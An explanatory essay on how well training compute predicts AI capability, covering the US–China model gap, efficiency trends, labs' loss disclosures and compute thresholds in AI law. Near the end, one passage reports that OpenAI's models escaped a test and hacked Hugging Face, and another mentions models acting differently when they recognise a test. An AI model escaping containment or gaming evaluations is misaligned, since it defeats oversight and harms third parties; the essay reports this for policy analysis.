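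Some Chinese companies are much richer than these start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, but it isn't clearly ahead of Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees. Both companies released new models on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on the ECI and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

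### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI found, from data up to the end of 2025, that every model to lead the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, concluded in November 2025 that the best Chinese model at the time, Kimi K2 Thinking, lagged behind the leading American models.

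The gap then seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. These figures are only roughly consistent, because 8 points take almost seven months at the recent average pace of 14 points a year. The lag in months depends on which earlier model counts as a match. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to outscore it.

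Other measures also show a lag of several months that is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months for open-weight models released before Kimi K3, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that the time has halved with each era. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

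The halving is based on three eras and on benchmarks that the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis picked by hand. In the first era, the open model that caught up came from Meta, which was not short of compute. By the time a follower matches the model that opened an era, the leaders have released better ones. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2 on the ECI, compared with 151.6 for K2.6.

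Newspapers often report the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Stanford's estimate was 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3% in October.

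Such percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where a scale starts. The ECI's zero is arbitrary. Scores of 155.5 and 160 differ by less than 3%, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost four months to rise that far. On a test marked out of 100, the percentage is well defined, but it shrinks as the leaders approach full marks, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

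### Kimi K3

If any model is evidence that compute has stopped predicting who leads, it should be Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder). Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had interpreted DeepSeek's V4 as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working.

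The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of knowledge, coding and office work into an Intelligence Index with a maximum of 100. The scores below come from the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and its report on K3, and all use the version of the index current in July. Cost is the average price of completing one task in the index.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
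|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $3.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 54 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 | – |

The price for Fable 5 is from June. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that no open-weight model scored above 44. Within about a month, a model from Zhipu had scored 51 and Moonshot's K3 had scored 57. K3 beat the best models from SpaceXAI and Meta, but not those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

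K3 was much better at some tasks than others. On Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, it ranked first for building web pages. Its rating was 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, which means it would win about 57% of direct comparisons. But The Decoder, citing Epoch AI's data, reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the latest frontier models.

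Moonshot's K3 also did well on private tests, which suggests that any tuning to public benchmarks doesn't fully explain its scores. In the follow-up post *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis reported that the model came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a set of realistic office tasks that no developer has seen. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run there than Opus 4.8.

The choice of index changes K3's lag by a factor of more than three. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that American models had reached K3's level 1.2 to 1.6 months before K3 did on Artificial Analysis' index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months before on the ECI. The ECI estimate uses a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, compared with about 160 for Fable 5. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at, make up 58% of Artificial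 Analysis' index. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where K3 is weak, and weights tests by how well they separate models. The ECI is the better guide to general capability, but K3's score on it came from a small number of benchmarks.

These lags are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is longer if the leader has sped up. Anthropic gave selected customers a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. If the trend of Chinese models continues, they would reach that level in March 2027, eleven months later. On Moonshot's steeper trend, it would get there in late December 2026. Both dates are extrapolations from a few models, and the ECI score for Mythos was converted from Anthropic's internal version of the index.

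Commentators drew very different conclusions from K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline claim largely on the Arena results. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his analysis "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, most directly challenged compute as a predictor. She argued that export controls and the huge investments of American technology companies both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. In her view, scarcity made Moonshot inventive, and a small lab "with taste" can reduce the compute needed to build a frontier model even if it can't afford to serve one. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, largely agreed, apart from his reservation about chips rented abroad.

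Evidence for the second half of Somaia's argument soon appeared. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, in its account of Fedasiuk's views, reports that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions because it lacked compute. The first half depends on what counts as a frontier model. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, thought K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in coding sessions, which is consistent with its lag on the ECI. Ball has an interest in the answer, as did the investors and politicians who wanted K3 to have closed the gap.

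SemiAnalysis's July statement was therefore only narrowly right. In August, Cloutier and colleagues, including Patel, wrote that K3 might score higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, though the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

K3's training compute is uncertain. The earlier estimate of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP assumed as many training tokens as for K2. If K3 instead used 45 trillion tokens, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Given Moonshot's reported 2.5x efficiency gain, matching either run with K2's methods would take 2.5 times as much compute, or 2.4 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable figure. Scaling01 cites estimates of close to 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.6, about the same as K3, but total size is a poor substitute because training compute depends on how many parameters are active.

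K3's lag allows a rough estimate of its deficit in effective compute. If the leaders' training budgets grow 3.6-fold a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' example, and their methods become three times as efficient each year, their effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. A model five months behind then has about 2.7 times less effective compute. If the leaders had ten times as much raw compute as Moonshot, Moonshot must have used its compute nearly four times as efficiently as they did. Research and distillation together could plausibly produce an advantage that large, but Moonshot needed a tenfold advantage to draw level.

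### After Kimi K3

Anthropic soon released Claude Opus 5, which pushed K3 down to fourth place, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro on 23 October. By then Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests in its index, so scores from July and October are not comparable. The table therefore compares Moonshot with the leader only within the same version of the index.

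| Date and version | Leader | Moonshot's best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September, v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| 24 October, v4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October, v5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The September scores for the American models come from The Code/X Archive, which reproduces Artificial Analysis' announcement. Moonshot's October scores on the same version come from *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). New American models explain only half of the widening of the gap between July and September, and the harder tests explain the rest. Fable 5 led K3 by 3 points in July and by 6 on the September version, where it scored 50.

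K3.1 Pro appeared to close the gap again. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported on 26 October that it had come fourth, and that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked second on a separate index of cybersecurity skills. K3.1 Pro was also 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task, 2.8 times less than Opus 5.5, but was slow and wordy.

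A day after 박's article, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, and K3.1 Pro was now 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra, though neither model had changed. For the first time, tests with private questions or hidden answers made up most of the index (60%), and the new coding test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, rather than only whether the code runs. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that models whose weights the public could already download scored even lower, at 32.

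Moonshot may have prepared its model for the old public tests, or the new tests may depend more on skills in which American models are strongest. The coding test supports the second explanation a little. Its questions are private, yet K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, even though Argon was 4 points ahead on the index as a whole. Either way, two revisions in a row widened the gap between models that were already released, so the 3-point gaps of July and October probably made the two countries look closer than they were.

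American labs then moved further ahead. According to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second by mid-November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, 19 points above K3.1 Pro's 46 on the same version of the index.

By late November some commentators expected the gap to keep growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls, immature domestic chips and measures against distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had already said that the gap might be widening, in a remark that Epoch AI quoted in April. If Ahmed's forecast is right, Chinese labs will return to the upper end of AISI's range for 2025, after a year in which they produced two of their best models relative to the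 frontier.

### When more compute did not produce the better model

The country with more compute has stayed ahead, but individual labs with more compute have done so much less reliably. The table pairs models released within seven weeks of each other in 2025, with training compute and ECI scores from one edition of Epoch AI's data. The last column shows how far ahead the model with more compute was.

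| More compute | Less compute | Compute ratio | ECI scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11× | 138.7 and 141.6 | −2.9 |
| Grok 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 88× | 138.7 and 139.3 | −0.6 |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 8× | 147.4 and 150.0 | −2.6 |
| Grok 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 104× | 147.4 and 145.3 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18× | 150.0 and 138.5 | +11.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4× | 145.3 and 145.1 | +0.2 |

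Both of xAI's models scored poorly for their compute. Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and lost to a Claude model trained with less than a tenth as much. This is partly because developers had access only to a version of Grok 3 that answered without reasoning first, while Claude 3.7 and R1 could reason. But Grok 3 was still only 2.2 points ahead of the March update of DeepSeek's V3, a non-reasoning model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

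Grok 4 was a reasoning model, and in July 2025 it narrowly passed OpenAI's o3. It kept the lead for four weeks, until GPT-5 overtook it with about an eighth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the ratio between them would have to be off by a factor of about eight for the two models to have used equal compute. Epoch AI's explanation is that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

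Something similar happened among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest training run and used more compute than GPT-5. When it came out in February 2025, it did not displace o1, a smaller model trained to reason, at the top of the ECI. In this case R&D compute predicted which lab led better than the size of the final training run did, because OpenAI's research budget also paid for the reasoning methods that kept it in front.

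Meta's and Google's failure to lead is harder to explain, because both can afford research on any scale. Meta recovered from Llama 4 with Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, close to the 156.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By early September, Meta ranked third among labs on Artificial Analysis' index. Its next flagship, Muse Wonder, scored 44 on version 5 of the index, 2 points below Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, although Artificial Analysis tested the standard model rather than the more capable Full version.

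Google fell further but recovered faster. In July, The Decoder cited a Bloomberg report that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because the model was missing its performance targets, especially in coding. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh, behind Moonshot and Zhipu. Less than eight weeks later, Google had the top model. Plentiful compute did not prevent the setback, but it probably shortened it. Although the revised index may also have helped, a lab with few chips could not have caught up so quickly just by changing its methods and training again.

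### How large does a lead in compute have to be?

The earlier regression suggested that a model with three times a rival's compute wins about 70% of the time, and one with ten times the compute 87%. Those odds are against a single rival, but to lead the frontier, a lab has to beat all of its many rivals at once. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

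The same calculation works for groups of labs. The table gives the approximate chance that the side with more compute has the best model, assuming each lab's efficiency is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The curve has the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer.

| Each rich lab's compute compared with each rival's | One rich lab, one rival | One rich lab, ten rivals | Three rich labs, ten rivals |
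|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 70% | 25% | 53% |
| 10× | 87% | 52% | 83% |
| 30× | 95% | 76% | 96% |

A lab with ten times the compute of each of ten rivals has about an even chance of beating them all. If there are three such labs, the chance that one of them leads rises to 83%. This roughly matches 2025 and 2026, when the leader was always American but Google, Meta and xAI each spent time behind a Chinese start-up. The percentages are rough, partly because labs copy one another, so their results are not independent. Leading labs also probably differ less in efficiency than the developers on a public leaderboard, which would make compute a better predictor than the table implies.

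A threefold lead in compute is therefore weak evidence about which of two labs has the better model, and no evidence that either leads the field. At about tenfold, R&D compute is a fairly reliable guide to which of two labs is ahead, and to which of two groups of labs has the best model. A forecaster would want a lead of well over thirtyfold to be confident that one particular lab will beat every compute-constrained rival. Final-run compute is less reliable at any ratio, since xAI lost despite eightfold and elevenfold leads.

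## How quickly does a fixed amount of compute stop indicating a fixed capability?

Knowing that one lab has ten times another's compute helps to rank them, but predicting what either lab's model can do requires a mapping from absolute amounts of compute to capability. Better methods steadily make any such mapping out of date. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast this happens, which range from 1.1x to 300x a year. At 3x a year, reaching a given capability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier.

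### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on a model's parameters N and training tokens D, and let both become more effective with each passing year Y:

L = E + A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

To reach the same loss Y years later, a lab can divide its parameter count N by e^(aY) and its training tokens D by e^(bY). Compute is 6 × N × D, so it falls by a factor of e^((a+b)Y). In language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction per year that is usually rounded to 3x. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier found a halving time of nine months for computer vision.

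Later estimates are mostly higher.

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | Pretraining loss | 3× | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families | Length of task completed | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | Overall judgement | 10× (2× to 50×) | 4 months |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, median | Artificial Analysis' index | 16× | 3 months |
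| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, weighted average | Artificial Analysis' index | 57× | 2 months |

The estimates differ partly because pretraining loss doesn't reflect any gains made after pretraining. The second estimate, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), uses a practical measure of capability and is still close to Ho's. But neither the Llama nor the Qwen family consists of reasoning models, so this estimate also leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's guess tries to include those gains, though there is too little public data on post-training compute to measure them.

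The two highest figures, often quoted as "60x a year", measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. The method takes a score on the index, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through them. The slope is the rate for that score. Rates range from 2x to 30,000x a year across scores because each line is drawn through between two and eight models. The average of 57x depends on subjective weights for the scores, and the median is 16x.

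Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, which here means the capability leading labs would gain from better methods if their compute stayed constant. The first model to reach a score may have been inefficient, as Grok 3 was, which makes its successors look efficient by comparison. Grok 3 is the first model on the trend line with the 30,000x rate. However, leaving out both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B only lowers the average from 57x to 44x and doesn't change the median.

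Followers can also distill existing models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can't fully explain the pace of efficiency gains, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

Better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain the highest rates. At 10x a year, DeepSeek's V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs differ by far less than that, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains most of the gain. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Ho's equation gives every lab the same efficiency in a given year, which is clearly false. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this kind of assumption could make a published growth rate up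 to nine times too high.

For a law meant to cover every model above some level of capability, the relevant rate is the catch-up rate, which measures how fast the minimum compute needed to reach that level falls. At rates between 3x and 60x a year, the compute needed falls to a tenth of its original amount in seven to 25 months. The MMLU-Pro regression, which implied that shared progress was worth 7.5x over about a year and a half, is near the low end of this range of rates.

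### Was DeepSeek-V3 ahead of the trend?

Pilz and Heim estimate in Just Security, based partly on the eight-month halving time, that a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million to train by early 2025. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is 1.9 times as much, about what one would have expected seven months earlier from the algorithmic trend alone.

Comparing the models in FLOP removes the effect of chip prices. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 6.2 over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches that trend if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are close to that figure.

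The data behind this trend end in 2023, before DeepSeek published the expert design it used in V3. Anyone who took the older estimate seriously in 2023 would have expected somebody to train a model like V3 for a few million dollars at about the time DeepSeek did. So V3 is good evidence that the decline continued, but poor evidence that compute-constrained labs cause it. DeepSeek still contributed to the trend, which continues only if people keep finding techniques, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Thinking Machines now use some of DeepSeek's.

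Being on trend is also a weak test when the trend is so uncertain. At Epoch AI's rate of 10x a year, a GPT-4-level model should have needed 1/56 as much compute after 21 months, and V3 used about nine times that amount. DeepSeek wanted the best model it could train, not a match for GPT-4 with the least compute, so this gap doesn't show that V3 was wasteful.

### Loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

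The clearest break with the earlier trend came from OpenAI, a lab with plenty of chips. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

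The table also includes capability scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' loss figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
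| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Extending the first line from February to November predicts a fall of less than 0.02. The second line gives almost 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

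Under an ordinary scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year, because the part above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that effective compute started growing much faster or that the law itself changed.

Part of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, that OpenAI concedes its test set is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and the token change can't explain a fall that began in 2026. Recent models may also do better because they train on more code and the test is made of code. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight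 models on code, web text and miscellaneous data in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and found that the three correlate strongly. That makes the code explanation less likely, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's chart also doesn't show how much compute each model used, an omission Raschka regrets, so it can't by itself separate better methods from bigger training runs. Anthropic's disclosures help with this, including a similar record that its chief science officer published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). On Anthropic's own test data, three successive Claude models had the same loss of 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025. The loss had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225.

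Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and many took far less. xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Grok 3 in early 2025, and by mid-2026 Anthropic had several models that were much more capable than Grok 3. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that better algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run.

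"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Even so, a mapping fitted to 2022–2025 failed in 2026 largely because of discoveries inside a company that has far more compute than its Chinese rivals. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His view fits the evidence that R&D compute predicts rank better than the final run's compute does.

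### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, even though its loss is clearly lower. Anthropic's three models with a loss of 0.279 score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

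Including reinforcement learning in total training compute only partly restores the link between compute and capability, because a small amount of reinforcement learning compute can have a large effect. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold then raises total training compute by only 9%, so capability would jump at almost constant compute on a chart of total FLOP. The problem shrinks as reinforcement learning takes a larger share. In R1 it took about 18% as much compute as pre-training, so a tenfold increase would multiply the total by 2.4.

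Ivanov measured how much open-weight models gain outside pre-training. In 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a constant pre-training loss, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Labs can fine-tune on a rival's outputs, so some of this gain may come from distillation, and the figure might differ for the leading closed models.

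These gains are also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have done little reinforcement learning in that setting. A mapping from compute to capability therefore has to specify the task if it includes reinforcement learning.

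Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, can also change capability without changing training compute. With the same training compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a 2025 version of Artificial Analysis' index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. Users can also let a model think for longer, or run many copies on one problem, long after its training compute has been measured. Training compute can therefore at best indicate what a model can do with a stated amount of inference compute.

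### Fixed thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to define frontier models. All three thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them. The table shows the effect on two of them if efficiency improves by 3x a year. "Old FLOP" means compute used with the methods of year 0.

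| Years later | A 10²⁵ run is worth, in old FLOP | FLOP that now match an old 10²⁵ run | A 10²⁶ run is worth, in old FLOP | FLOP that now match an old 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After three years, a lab could match the capability that California's compute threshold originally indicated, using little more compute than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. If efficiency improved 10x a year, this would become possible in less than 18 months.

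Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 with between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 used at least twelve times as much compute and is above the threshold, but it scores about 17 points lower on the ECI. A rule based on that threshold would therefore cover Grok 3 but not Kimi K3, the more capable model.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips have the same weakness. backslashN points out that some proposals would let labs publish their algorithms freely, assuming that every cluster big enough to use them dangerously is monitored. If frontier training takes less compute than the proposals assume, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

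### Can thresholds be repaired?

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold from time to time. Anthropic has urged them since June 2026 to lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. If efficiency improves 3x a year, that change would offset 25 months of progress, but at 10x a year it would offset only one year. To keep the error below a factor of two, lawmakers would have to revise the threshold every eight months at the 3x rate and every four months at the 10x rate.

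Each revision would need current compute and capability figures for the most efficient models, and many labs don't publish their compute. Lower thresholds would also cover more developers, many of them with harmless models. Incidents may prompt revisions more than schedules do. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request after its own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The law had not covered that incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

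A threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. A regulator would need to know only how much compute the biggest runs used, and wouldn't have to estimate algorithmic progress. This suits rules meant for the leading labs, though final-run compute identifies them imperfectly. A tenth of Grok 3's compute would have been 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, was trained with an eleventh of Grok 3's compute, so the rule would have exempted the better model. A relative threshold is also unsuitable for dangers that don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when larger models appear, yet the rising threshold would eventually exempt new models with the same ability.

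Effective compute would correct for better methods directly, but a regulator would need to know each lab's efficiency multiplier. A lab can measure its multiplier by training small models with old and new methods, but it would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to prove the result. A multiplier measured on small models also may not hold for large ones.

Pretraining loss reflects gains in pre-training efficiency without anyone having to list the techniques, but converting it into effective compute requires knowing the floor, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Loss fell from 0.902 for o3 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use, which comes from different text, that drop corresponds to about 3 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero and 16 times as much if it is 0.5.

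Pachocki proposes skipping the conversion and using loss itself. Labs would agree on common loss limits, and would not go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Labs can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At its pace since February, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at its earlier pace.

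Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to using it as a limit. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable, and would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A lab could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it ends pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives an extreme case: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. If his result for open-weight models also holds for closed ones, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

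Capability tests directly measure what the law is about, and they don't require an estimate of compute or efficiency. But testers need access to models before release. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. If a point means the same as on the public index, the gap is about half a year of progress that outsiders could not see. Testers also need enough inference compute to bring out a model's full ability, private questions that developers haven't trained on, and a way to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it recognises the test.

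Some of this access may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how Anthropic divides its compute and says the company will give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators.

Tests still can't entirely replace compute thresholds, because nobody can test a model before it exists and regulators can't test every existing model. Regulators can use a threshold to decide which developers have to report their plans and submit to testing, then use the test results to decide what further duties apply. The threshold can be low and fairly inaccurate for this purpose, since including a harmless model results in one unnecessary test.
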